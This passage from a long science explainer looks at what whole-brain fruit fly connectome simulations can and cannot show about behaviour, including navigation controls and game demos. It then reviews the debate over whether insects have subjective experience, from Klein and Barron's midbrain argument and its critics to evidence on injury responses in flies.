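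The model was less accurate for smell. In a living fly, an odor activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, a brain region where flies learn about smells. In the model, any odor activated 68 percent of them, and the activity continued after the odor stopped. To get a realistic response, Minnick and colleagues had to cut one class of synapses to 15 percent of their strength.

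The model also needed that correction to learn to associate an odor with punishment. In training, a simulated punishment signal weakened the synapses that lead out of the mushroom body. Before training, every simulated fly walked to the odor, and afterward none of 20 did. But with the uncorrected network, the flies avoided the odor just as much after punishment without any odor, so they hadn't learned to connect the two. With the corrected network, they avoided the odor only if the punishment had come with it.

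### A hand-written rule that finds the food

The team's most striking result came from a navigation test in which simulated flies walked through nine arenas with 32 odor sources behind walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 30.25 sources on average, while those with shuffled wiring reached 5.80. The team concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

But the network doesn't do the steering. A short program compares the odor on the two sides of the head and computes a number $e$ between −1 and 1. The network contributes one other number, the valence $v$, which is the activity of mushroom body neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. When $v$ is positive, the program multiplies the size of the steps on the side with more odor by

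$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v,$$

and never goes below 0.3. Smaller steps on one side turn the fly toward that side. Even a slight difference in odor brings $|e|$ close to 1. With the real wiring, $v$ is about 1.41, the formula gives a negative number, and the steps shrink to 30 percent of their size. With shuffled wiring, $v$ is about 0.11 and the steps shrink only to 91 percent, so the fly hardly turns. It may miss the food simply because one number is too small.

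In November, Mauricio Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt the experiment to test this. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports how many of the 32 sources the flies reached, first with the valence the network produced and then with the valence fixed at 1.

| | Original experiment | Rebuild | Rebuild, valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
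| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 | |

Simulated flies with shuffled or damaged brains navigated as well as flies with the real wiring when the valence was fixed. When the steering rule was switched off, flies with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. In the male fly's nervous system, where Muñoz Arias rescaled the valence separately for each network, flies with shuffled wiring reached 23.6 sources and flies with the real wiring reached 19.7.

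The rebuild fell short of the original score by more than the margin Muñoz Arias had set in advance, but the original data support the same conclusion. Minnick and colleagues found that simulated flies without a mushroom body reached every source in a smaller arena once the team fixed the valence, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. When they replayed recorded leg commands with the senses disconnected, the flies found almost nothing. Navigation in this model therefore depends on sensory feedback, but the program, rather than the connectome, uses that feedback.

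### Reflexes without walking

Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male nervous systems in simulated bodies to see what they did on their own. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. Pushing a leg joint made the motor neurons that resist the push more active, although in the female this happened in only one direction. Individual legs produced a stepping rhythm, but only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with simpler ones whose firing rate varies smoothly. In the male, a looming disc activated escape neurons on the side it came from.

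Neither fly could stand. Their bodies stayed as low as a limp fly's, their six legs never coordinated, and they tipped over. In free flight they rolled or pitched past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. To get steady walking and flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers that the connectome could command. He cites two other 2026 simulations, by Amandeep and by Aldunate Rodríguez, that also put whole nervous systems into bodies. Aldunate Rodríguez also catalogs which behaviors emerge and which don't.

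Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped make the female map, suggested in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that the body's local loops drive most actions. If they do, one would expect reflexes to appear first in simulations. Coordinating the loops is harder. Muñoz Arias suspects that the models fail at it because synapse counts are a poor measure of connection strength, because neuromodulators and most electrical synapses are missing, or because the simulated body moves differently from a real one.

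Muñoz Arias shuffled the wiring at several levels. Shuffling connections across the whole nervous system, or within broad classes of neuron, silenced MN9. Shuffling them among neurons of the same type made little difference to the male's sugar response and didn't weaken the female's. Keeping each neuron's partners but shuffling the synapse counts nearly abolished the response in both. So feeding depends on which types of neuron connect to which, and how strongly, while the exact partners within a type hardly matter. They matter more for the leg reflex, which also weakened in most versions of the test when connections were shuffled within a type.

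The firing rates are less stable than the patterns. With the same sugar input, map, neuron model and synaptic strength, MN9 fired about 20 times a second in this study and 1.9 times a second in the October one. The two studies counted 41.8 million and 35.7 million synapses in the same animal, and they also prepared the network differently.

### Training a controller shaped like the brain

In February, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University had taken the opposite approach and trained as much as they could around the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* uses the wiring of the female fly's brain as the structure of a controller. An encoder compresses up to 1,253 sensor readings, signals pass along the fly's real connections, and a decoder turns the result into 59 commands to the body. Training leaves the synapse counts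 fixed and adjusts the encoder, the decoder, the rule by which neurons update and a set of numbers for each neuron.

The controller first imitated an ordinary neural network that could already walk and fly, and then improved through trial and reward. It learned to start walking, turn and fly steadily, all of which the untrained models failed to do.

Unlike Brunton's team, Jin and colleagues ran the controls. They trained a shuffled connectome, a random network and an ordinary neural network in the same way as the fly's connectome, and measured how far the body's orientation strayed from its target. On the sharpest turn in the comparison, the error was 8.3 degrees with the fly's wiring, 13.6 with shuffled wiring, 13.9 with the ordinary network and 125 with the random network. The fly's wiring also had the lowest error at every other speed and turning rate.

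The comparison wasn't quite even, because the fly network kept its synapse counts and signs while every connection in the shuffled network had the same strength. When the team gave the fly network connections of equal strength too, its error on the sharpest turn rose to 11.0 degrees, which removed about half of its advantage over the shuffled network. The remaining advantage is good evidence that the fly's pattern of connections helps a controller learn to move a fly's body. But the shuffled and ordinary networks also learned to walk, so learning to walk isn't evidence that the controller works as a fly does.

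There are signs that the controller works differently from a real fly's nervous system. The map covers only the brain, so the trained decoder has to replace the nerve cord. The controller also treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas the Shiu model and Minnick and colleagues treat it as inhibitory. Making glutamate excitatory in the Shiu model spoiled its response to bitter tastes, but this controller still learned to walk well, presumably because training can compensate for a wrong sign.

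### The male map and the September demonstrations

In September 2026 Berg and colleagues published their map of the male fly in *Cell*. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) credits the work to a team at Janelia, the Cambridge Connectomics Group and Google Research. The map joins the eyes' optic lobes, the central brain and the nerve cord in one wiring diagram of about 166,700 neurons. Anyone could download it, so programmers at home could try to connect a simulated fly's eyes to its motor neurons.

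Within days, programmers had the simulated fly playing video games. Gizmodo (2026) reported that Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, used each frame of the shooter Doom to stimulate the fly's sensory neurons and converted the resulting activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, other programmers connected the fly to Minecraft and to Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Someone used it to trade cryptocurrency, and a Reddit user worried that people were torturing it.

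Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of these projects don't show a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The builder of the Beat Saber demonstration said the system had trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others, and didn't use the visual input much. A system like that can hit the blocks by reproducing the timing of a familiar song. In other projects, the programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself until it played well. As with the sphinx, the training produces the behavior, and the connectome is "beside the point". Mineault considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

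*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist project that connects a simulated male fly nervous system to a webcam and a small walking robot. In a living fly, many cells in the first stages of vision don't spike, but pass signals on continuously as their voltage rises and falls. The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which send nothing until they reach a threshold, so the visual signal stopped at the medulla, the second stage of the optic lobe. The neurons that carry vision into the central brain fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the camera image. According to the same page, the Doom and Mario programs send their images in before the point where the signal stopped and add current or noise, yet their builders still report weak or silent responses further on.

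The robot's builder got around the problem by replacing the earlier stages of vision with ordinary software, which computed the motion in the image and sent the result directly to the fly's motion-detecting neurons. The connectome then passed the signal on to the steering neurons, but the response was lopsided. When the software activated the detectors for front-to-back motion in both eyes, the left steering neuron DNa02 fired 26 times a second and the right one only twice.

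Another problem was in the smell circuits, where about 410 neurons switched on at nearly any stimulus, fired 400 times a second, and never switched off, which kept the whole network active. Minnick and colleagues ran into similar runaway activity in the same part of the brain. In a game, activity like this could keep triggering button presses no matter what was on the screen.

### What a control has to show

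Let $B$ be a behavior, such as walking, and $H$ the hypothesis that the model resembles the fly's nervous system in the ways that produce it. The behavior supports $H$ to the extent that the ratio

$$\frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \text{not } H)}$$

is greater than 1. With a trained decoder the ratio can be close to 1, because a worm's wiring can walk too. Controls with random or shuffled wiring are a way to estimate the bottom half of the ratio, but only if the comparison is fair.

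Unequal tuning makes it unfair. A connectome leaves settings such as synaptic strength open, so modelers often adjust them until the real wiring works and then reuse them for the shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows that this can favor the real wiring even when neither is better. If the modeler selects settings by the real wiring's score, and both wirings have normally distributed scores, the expected false advantage is

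$$\sigma(1-\rho)\lambda.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much scores vary between settings, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and $\lambda$ grows as the modeler keeps a smaller share of the settings. For example, if $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, keeping the half of the settings where the real wiring does best gives $\lambda \approx 0.80$ and a false advantage of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth gives $\lambda \approx 1.75$ and a false advantage of 0.09.

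Tuning each wiring separately removes this bias, but the best settings may be ones that no fly has. In a model of odor learning, Liu found that memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring out of the mushroom body than with shuffled wiring, whether the settings were shared or tuned separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. At the value that brain imaging suggests for one key setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, so the lower accuracy reflects a fault in the model more than anything about the fly. The compass circuit, by contrast, needed the real wiring in every comparison Liu tried.

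Shuffling can also change something the modeler did not mean to test. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foragers for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly brain and others with shuffled versions. The shuffled foragers did better. In the fly, only 0.012 percent of the smell neurons' output goes directly to the descending neurons that command movement. Standard shuffling raised that to more than 10 percent, which gave the shuffled foragers a shortcut from smell to action. When Park shuffled only the connections in between, the average difference nearly disappeared. When Park added the shortcut to the fly's network, that network did better in all ten runs.

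With five shuffled networks for comparison, the real network has a one in three chance of scoring highest or lowest by luck. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 39 shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias, who used five or ten, treats any single result of this kind only as an indication.

Each link between the network and the body needs its own control. Fixing the valence at 1 was a good control because it removed the network's influence and left the rest of the loop running. A modeler can do the same with any trained or hand-written link by feeding it a constant value, random activity, or the output of another brain. If the simulated fly still walks or finds food, we can learn little about the wiring from that behavior.

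Passing all these tests would show that the measured wiring contributes to a behavior. Modelers would also have to compare the model's activity with recordings from flies, and check that silencing a neuron has the same effect in both, to show that the wiring contributes in the same way as in a fly's brain. So far the sugar response comes closest. It needs no trained decoder or steering rule, and it disappears when the wiring between cell types changes. The Shiu team also confirmed many of the model's feeding predictions in living flies, although they had used the same response to set the model's one fitted constant. No simulated walk has passed comparable tests.

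## The midbrain argument for experience in insects

A computer model can inherit experience from a fly only if flies have experience. In 2016 the neurobiologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein, both then at Macquarie University in Sydney, argued in the journal *PNAS* that insects do have experience. They restated the argument in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) for other researchers to criticize. The argument is based on how insect brains are organized and has four steps.

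1. In humans, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and other structures deep in the brain, rather than on the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. These structures support experience because they combine what the senses detect, how the body is moving and what it needs into a single internal model of the animal in its surroundings.
3. The insect brain builds an internal model of the same kind.
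4. So insects have the capacity for experience too.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker supplied the first two steps, and Barron and Klein added the step about insects. Jonathan Birch describes the result as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022). If Merker is wrong about people, the analogy gives no reason to think that insects feel anything.

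In their *PNAS* paper, Barron and Klein wrote that the central complex generates a "neural simulation" of the moving insect. They meant the estimate that the insect's own neurons make of where it is and how it is moving, not a computer simulation.

### Telling self-caused motion from outside motion

When a fly turns left, the image of the room sweeps to the right across its eyes. It would sweep the same way if the room turned around a motionless fly. Any moving animal with good eyes has to tell the two cases apart, which biologists call the reafference problem.

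Let $s$ be the speed at which the fly turns, $w$ the speed at which an object moves around it, and $m$ the speed of the object's image across the eye, with leftward motion positive. Then

$$m = w - s.$$

The eye supplies only $m$. If the brain also has an estimate $\hat{s}$ of the fly's turning, it can recover the object's motion as $\hat{w} = m + \hat{s}$. Suppose a fly turns left at 100 degrees per second while another fly drifts left at 20. The other fly's image moves right at 80 degrees per second, so $m = -80$, and adding 100 gives the correct answer, 20. The image of the walls moves right at 100 degrees per second, so the same correction gives zero for them.

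One source for $\hat{s}$ is an efference copy, a copy of the movement command, which the brain uses to predict how the turn will change the image. Fruit flies have such signals. But when a gust of wind turns the fly, there is no command to copy, so the animal also has to use other senses.

Merker argued that an animal does better to correct all its senses for the body's movement once, in one place, than to correct each sense separately, because different senses carry different information about how the body is moving. He thinks that this is also where experience comes from. *Insects join the consciousness fray* (Merker, 2016) describes a decision-maker inside a map of the body, which sits inside a map of the world, all in one set of coordinates centered on the animal. The animal then faces a world from inside a body, which Merker regards as the typical condition of a creature that feels.

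### The evidence from vertebrates

"Midbrain" is a loose name for the structures in Merker's theory, since they also include the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the hypothalamus. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, arranged by direction, as well as signals about balance and eye position. That is enough information to separate the body's own movement from movement outside it. The hypothalamus tracks the body's needs. In the basal ganglia, possible actions compete for control of the body.

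Klein and Barron cite brain damage and anesthesia as evidence that experience depends on these structures. Damage to the midbrain can remove experience altogether, but they know of no part of the cortex whose loss reliably does so, although cortical damage can remove a whole category of experience, such as sight. Many general anesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and renewed activity there predicts when people will wake from anesthesia or recover from a coma.

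This evidence supports the claim that people need the midbrain to have experiences. The argument also requires the midbrain to be sufficient for experience, which is harder to show because the midbrain might only keep the cortex awake while the cortex produces the experience. To argue for sufficiency, Merker relied partly on children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex and still respond to some of what happens around them.

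### The same jobs in an insect brain

An insect brain looks nothing like a midbrain. Klein and Barron compare what the parts do.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Registering the body's needs | Hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | Small clusters of neurons that release neuromodulators |
| Learning what things are worth | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
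| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

The central complex receives signals about polarized light, moving objects and the position of the insect's body. Insects need it for turning, reaching and aiming at targets. Its best understood part is a ring-shaped compass, in which a spot of activity moves as the insect turns. During a fast turn of 150 to 200 degrees per second, the spot crosses one of the ring's 16 wedges in 0.11 to 0.15 seconds.

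The compass also keeps working in the dark. Seelig and Jayaraman recorded from flies that stood still in darkness for about seven seconds on average. The spot drifted during these pauses, typically by about 44 degrees, with no overall bias to either side. Eran Kopel (2026), in *Does a label survive the loop?*, calculates from these recordings that the ring can keep four directions distinct for about 7 seconds and two for about 29. In another experiment, researchers used light to create a new spot elsewhere on the ring. The old spot disappeared, and the new one stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away. So the ring holds an estimate of heading that persists after the visual cues are gone, as one would expect of part of an internal model.

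Merker himself had excluded insects in 2007. He relied on a 1989 account, inspired by a walking robot, in which the insect's brain gathers information but nerve clusters further down the body select the actions. Klein and Barron call this outdated, because small lesions near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start voluntary movements. The *Nature* map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord has since lent support to part of the older account, because it suggests that the regions for navigation and learning only supervise local loops in the body. Those regions could still select where the fly goes while local circuits control its legs, so the map doesn't refute Klein and Barron. But it suggests that a fly can do a good deal without using its internal model.

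By 2016 Merker had come to think that insects might well qualify as having experience. He wanted physiologists to check whether insects combine signals from different senses in one set of coordinates centered on the animal. Klein and Barron had shown only that the signals arrive in the same region, which doesn't establish that they share coordinates.

Some critics worry that insect brains are too small for experience, since even a honeybee, whose brain is large for an insect, has fewer than a million neurons. Klein and Barron answer that neuron number matters only if it affects how the brain is organized. Merker agrees, and points out that a black-and-white view from one human eye, at full sharpness, would take only about 164,000 pixels, so the mechanism of experience might not need many neurons even in people.

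### Where the argument stops

The argument doesn't apply to every animal with neurons. Box jellyfish hunt using eyes with lenses, but each eye steers the muscle near it, and no center combines the information. The worm *C. elegans* has a central nervous system, and it can learn and combine several senses, but it can't locate itself or anything else in space. Hungry worms wander at random, whereas hungry ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm, whose wiring gave the digital sphinx its fly-like walk, has no experience.

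Edelman, Moyal and Fekete (2016), in *To bee or not to bee?*, accept that insects may feel but question this verdict on worms. They think experience can include a sense of being a self in a place, but that an animal without this sense might have experience of another kind. They also object that Merker never explains why combining information should produce any feeling.

### Does the midbrain produce experience?

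Brian Key, who studies brain development at the University of Queensland, wrote in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016) that no plausible scientific theory places experience in the midbrain. He also wrote that Klein and Barron had likened processing in the insect brain to processing that isn't conscious even in humans.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) reports that removing the superior colliculus from rodents and monkeys impaired their vision only modestly. But people who lose their primary visual cortex go blind, and damage to certain areas further along the visual pathway can take away their experience of color. It also reports that children with hydranencephaly keep varying amounts of cortex, and that most die in infancy. Children who lack both cortex and midbrain also respond to stimuli, so a response may be only a reflex.

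Klein and Barron had already answered the point about blindness in *Insect consciousness* (2016), their reply to the commentaries. They distinguish the capacity to have any experience from the contents of experience at a given moment. Someone with a damaged visual cortex loses visual contents but can still hear music or have a headache. Blindness therefore shows that the cortex contributes to human experience, which Klein and Barron never denied.

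Their answer works less well for the superior colliculus, which they match to the central complex in insects. If an animal can lose the superior colliculus and still see, that structure can't be essential to visual experience. They could rely on the rest of the midbrain instead, since they leave open which parts matter most, but that would make the comparison with insects less exact. Key and colleagues, however, don't accept behavior as evidence of experience in insects. Because a monkey can't say what it sees, the evidence that it still sees also comes from its behavior.

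The two sides also read the anesthesia research differently. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson pointed out that, according to one of the studies Klein and Barron cite, a minimal amount of cortical activity is necessary for consciousness to return. Klein and Barron replied that the study's wording is "only minimal" activity, and that almost all of it was in the anterior cingulate cortex. People with damage to both sides of that area may stop moving and speaking, but there is good evidence that they remain conscious.

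Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg (2016), in *Insect consciousness: Fine-tuning the hypothesis*, mostly support Klein and Barron but find parts of Merker's theory controversial. They suggest that the mammalian cortex took over functions that deeper structures performed in the ancestors of mammals. If so, people with a damaged cortex are a poor guide to animals that never had a cortex. Key's evidence would then not count against insects, but human patients would also provide weaker support for Merker's theory.

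In 2016 Key suggested a test of his own, which was to look for "observer" networks that monitor the brain's own processing of the senses. Klein and Barron replied that insects have such networks, if the term means networks that summarize sensory signals and feed the results back. In 2021 Key and colleagues proposed a more specific test, which requires a hierarchy of circuits that predict the brain's own sensory processing. They concluded that the fruit fly's brain lacks the necessary connections, and that flies therefore can't feel pain. They describe this as support for the default assumption that insects lack experience, rather than as proof.

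Their requirement is as open to dispute as Merker's theory. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) write in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that scientists don't agree on what produces consciousness even in humans. The midbrain argument therefore gives some reason to think that flies feel, but it depends on a minority view of the human brain.

### Could the same functions run without experience?

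Even if Merker is right that the midbrain builds a unified internal model, and insects build one too, the philosopher Christopher Hill and the biologist Shelley Adamo doubt that this would be enough for experience. An insect could perhaps build such a model without experiencing anything. Adamo also raises the case of robots. Allen-Hermanson had earlier coined the phrase "natural zombies" for bees that lack experience in this way.

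Klein and Barron see two worries behind this objection. One is the general puzzle of why any physical process should feel like something. They don't claim to solve it, but they expect the apparent gap between brain function and experience to close as science advances. They aren't persuaded otherwise by the fact that people can imagine a creature that has the same brain function but feels nothing.

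The other worry is about the burden of proof. In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behavior by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. Klein and Barron reply that this rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process. They think experience is ancient and widespread, and they argue that applying the rule assumes what the critics need to prove. Morgan later added that a higher process is acceptable when there is independent evidence for it, and Klein and Barron say their comparison of brains is such evidence.

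This is a good answer to anyone who treats the absence of experience as the only acceptable default. But it doesn't address a more ordinary reason for doubt, which is that the brain solves some problems of self-motion outside awareness. People correct their posture and steady their gaze without feeling the calculations involved. To show that the internal model differs from these processes, Klein and Barron need the human evidence that Key disputes. The zombie objection is therefore more convincing to someone who already doubts Merker.

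### Phenomenal interface theory

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe more exactly what they think the insect brain does. They begin with a choice faced by a foraging bee, which needs to collect nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home, and avoid predators. How much each matters depends on how hungry the bee is and what the colony lacks.

A bee can't solve this problem just by adding everything up with fixed weights. Suppose one option offers 4 units of food and no safety, another offers 4 units of safety and no food, and a third offers 1.5 units of each. If the weights on food and safety add up to one, at least one of the first two options scores 2 or more, while the third scores 1.5, so the bee would never choose the third option, even on a day when it needed some of both.

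In the theory, the brain therefore works out a list of values for each possible action $a$, with one entry for each need:

$$\mathbf{Q}(a) = \big(Q_{\text{food}}(a),\ Q_{\text{safety}}(a),\ \dots\big).$$

To fill in the list, the brain has to combine signals from the senses, the body's own movement, its internal state and what the animal has learned. These signals come in different forms, so the brain must convert them into a common one. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface and write the conversion as $\pi$. In insects, the system consists of the central complex, the mushroom bodies and small groups of neurons that release neuromodulators. The mushroom bodies hold what the insect has learned about an object, which affects whether the central complex turns the insect toward or away from it. Internal state matters too, since the smell of food attracts a fly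 only when the fly is hungry.

Klein and Barron think this process gives an insect a point of view. The insect represents the world as seen "from here", and things in that world are good or bad for it. An insect can have this perspective without a concept of self or a detailed picture of its surroundings. The final choice between actions comes afterward and isn't part of the theory.

They are open about the theory's limits. They assume from the outset that activity in structures of this kind is enough for experience, and then look for a process whose features match those of experience. Someone who accepted the zombie objection in 2016 can therefore raise it again against $\pi$. But researchers can use the theory to decide what to look for in a living fly or a computer model.

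### Kopel's test on three fly connectomes

Klein and Barron give no numbers, and Kopel set out to supply some. He started from theories in which experience requires a system to read its own state repeatedly. A signal must then return to the neurons that read it before it gets lost in the rest of the brain. He looked for groups of neurons whose wiring would allow this.

He imagined a walker moving through the connectome. From neuron $j$, the walker steps to neuron $i$ with probability

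$$\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{kj}},$$

the share of $j$'s output synapses that connect to $i$. A group of neurons is a compartment if the walker stays in it for longer than it takes to mix, meaning for its position inside the group to stop depending on where it started.

Kopel used only the wiring of the male fly's whole nervous system to search for the group of neurons that a random walk along the connections is least likely to leave. The search found 727 neurons, which make up the compass system and the visual pathway that feeds it. A walk stayed in this group for 9.3 steps and took 4.8 to mix, meaning that its position no longer depended much on where it started. In the mushroom body, a walk stayed for 3.5 steps but needed 16.5 to mix. In random groups of 727 neurons, it left after about one step.

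Kopel then rehearsed the analysis on the map of the female brain and set five criteria. He registered them publicly before he looked at the wiring of a third animal, the female in the *Nature* map. He ran the registered test once, on 14 November 2026, counting every connection, and also reported the same measures using only connections of five or more synapses.

| Criterion for the compass system | Required | All connections | Five or more synapses |
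|---|---|---|---|
| Share of walkers lost per step | Below 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| Staying time divided by mixing time | Above 1.3 | 1.396 | 0.84 |
| Trace of the starting neuron left after 8 steps (0 is none, 1 is complete) | Below 0.6 | 0.413 | 0.90 |
| Average difference between two starting points that an outsider could detect | Below 0.37 | 0.307 | 0.360 |
| Mushroom body's link to the central complex, relative to the link from the first smell center | At least 3 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

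Some criteria also required the compass system to differ from the mushroom body and the smell center. It did when Kopel counted every connection, so the third animal met all five criteria.

Two of the results depend on weak connections. When Kopel removes single-synapse connections, the ratio of staying time to mixing time falls to 1.27, just short of the required 1.3. Removing two-synapse connections as well lowers the ratio to 1.10 and raises the trace of the starting neuron to 0.69, so both criteria fail. In the other two animals, both criteria hold until Kopel removes much stronger connections.

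The third animal's map may be at fault. Only 22 percent of the output synapses that software detected in it lead to an identified neuron, and the compass system's ring neurons have especially few of these. When Kopel thinned the male's connections in the same pattern, the male failed in the same way. Nobody has checked the synapse detector by hand in that part of the brain, so Kopel leaves open whether the missing synapses are an error or a real difference.

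When Kopel counted every connection, the mushroom body was not a compartment in any of the three animals. He describes it and the central complex as two coupled systems, "one closed and one leaky". This fits poorly with a theory that treats the two as parts of one interface, but it doesn't refute the theory. Klein and Barron never said that the interface should retain its signals, and a system that gathers information from across the brain might well leak.

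Kopel says that passing the test "is not evidence of experience". The test can only rule systems out. It measures wiring rather than activity, and a step of the walk doesn't correspond to any length of time. But it does show, without needing to assume it, that the circuit at the center of Barron and Klein's argument stands out in the wiring of three flies.

### What a simulated fly would have

Kopel's test needs only a table of synapse counts. If the fly passes, so does a computer model built from that table, even before anyone runs it, and so does the file that stores the table. Including the central complex in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model has experience. Klein and Barron would ask whether the model uses that wiring to track a body in space and weigh the body's needs.

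The compass is the natural first thing to check in Eon's virtual fly. If it works, the spot of activity should move around the ring as the simulated body turns, and stay in place for a while in the dark. Eon hasn't reported whether this happens, and even a working compass would matter little in a fly whose vision barely affects where it goes.

It is clearer that the virtual fly can't weigh its needs, since it has no hunger and can't learn what anything is worth. In phenomenal interface theory, things are good or bad for an insect because of its needs and its past. Sugar can make the virtual fly extend its proboscis, but hunger can't make the sugar matter more to it.

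Minnick and colleagues came closer with their untrained model, whose mushroom body could learn whether to approach an odor. But their hand-written steering program performed the function that Klein and Barron assign to the central complex. The model contains both halves of the proposed interface, but nobody has shown them working together.

Researchers could test this in a better model. They could turn the simulated body without a command, as a gust of wind would, and see whether the model corrects for the movement. They could starve the simulated fly and check whether the same odor becomes more attractive, and whether silencing the central complex then stops the fly from heading toward the food. Merker's question about shared coordinates would be easier to answer in a simulation than in an insect, because researchers can record every simulated neuron at once.

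Klein and Barron's argument is about function, so it might seem that any machine with the right functions, including a model that passed all of these tests, would have to count as having experience. Engineers are already working on some of these functions. In *Simulation of the Arthropod Central Complex*, Pickard, Quinn and Szczecinski simulated that structure as a step toward robots that track their own motion.

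In 2016 Klein and Barron wrote that, as far as they knew, no existing artifact had experience. In 2025 they added that to have experience, a system must solve the problem in the right way, by something like the conversion $\pi$. They doubt that room-cleaning robots do this, although these robots can be said to move, locate themselves and map a room. They note that deep reinforcement learning has a lot in common with what the interface does, but the networks it trains are mostly feedforward, with signals passing in one direction, whereas insect brains are full of loops. A faithful fly emulation would be a better candidate for experience than either, since it would copy the fly's way of solving the problem.

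Whether it would qualify depends on how much detail belongs in $\pi$, which Klein and Barron leave unsettled. They say their claim concerns the interface as it exists in living things, but also that the right description of it will almost surely be in terms of information processing, so the theory "is not bound to biological systems". They call the case of computers an open, empirical question. Edelman and colleagues are also willing to separate experience from living tissue, but they suspect that a brain's continuous activity may matter in a way that a digital computer's discrete steps can't reproduce.

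## Responses to injury and threat in flies and bees

The midbrain argument depends on a disputed theory of the human brain. Other researchers rely less on theory and instead injure or threaten insects, looking for responses that would be hard to explain if the insects felt nothing.

### Nociception without pain

A fruit fly on a floor heated to 46°C moves away. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, all insects act to reduce their exposure to harmful stimuli. This response, called nociception, helps an insect survive whether or not it feels anything. The simplest version needs only a sensory neuron that detects damage and a pathway from it to a muscle. A withdrawal reflex is almost as likely in an insect that feels nothing as in one that feels, so seeing the reflex barely changes the odds that the insect is sentient.

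Learning to avoid harm may not require a complex nervous system. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch notes that the worm *C. elegans* and rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can both learn to avoid a noxious stimulus. He doesn't rule out that a disconnected spinal cord is conscious, but he thinks it would be credulous to infer this from the learning alone.

An animal can also be injured without reacting. The paper most often cited against insect pain, published by Craig Eisemann and coauthors in 1984, relies partly on such cases. Abraham Rowe, summarizing a recent reassessment of it for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes it as the primary evidence for that side. Eisemann's team reported that an insect with an injured foot keeps using the leg with the same force. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023), Crump,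 Gibbons and colleagues reply that nobody measured the force. They add that soldiers sometimes keep fighting with life-threatening wounds, so an animal that ignores an injury in one situation may still be able to feel pain in another.

### Hypersensitivity after a lost leg

Injury can make a fruit fly oversensitive to heat for weeks, as Khuong, Wang and colleagues found in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (2019). They put flies in a shallow chamber on a hot plate and counted their jumps. Uninjured flies hardly jumped at temperatures up to 38°C, but at 42°C each jumped about three times a minute. The team then cut off the right middle leg of other flies and tested them at intervals over the next three weeks. Each test used nine batches of ten flies, and whoever counted the jumps on video didn't know which flies had lost a leg.

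The injured flies behaved normally for two days, but by day 5 they were jumping at 38°C. The effect peaked by day 7 and was still there after day 21. Doctors call this kind of hypersensitivity allodynia, meaning that something normally harmless sets off a pain response. At 42°C the injured flies jumped no more than uninjured flies.

The injured flies also walked at normal speed, so someone who watched only their walking, as Eisemann's team did with injured insects, would have concluded that losing a leg had no lasting effect.

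Khuong and colleagues looked for what had changed by first stimulating the stump. This produced no response because the stump's damage-sensing neurons had gradually withered. They then stimulated the intact leg on the other side and recorded from a muscle at the end of the escape circuit. In injured flies, the muscle responded about 0.2 milliseconds sooner and for 0.2 milliseconds longer. Because the wound was on the right and the stimulus on the left, this suggested a change in the central nervous system.

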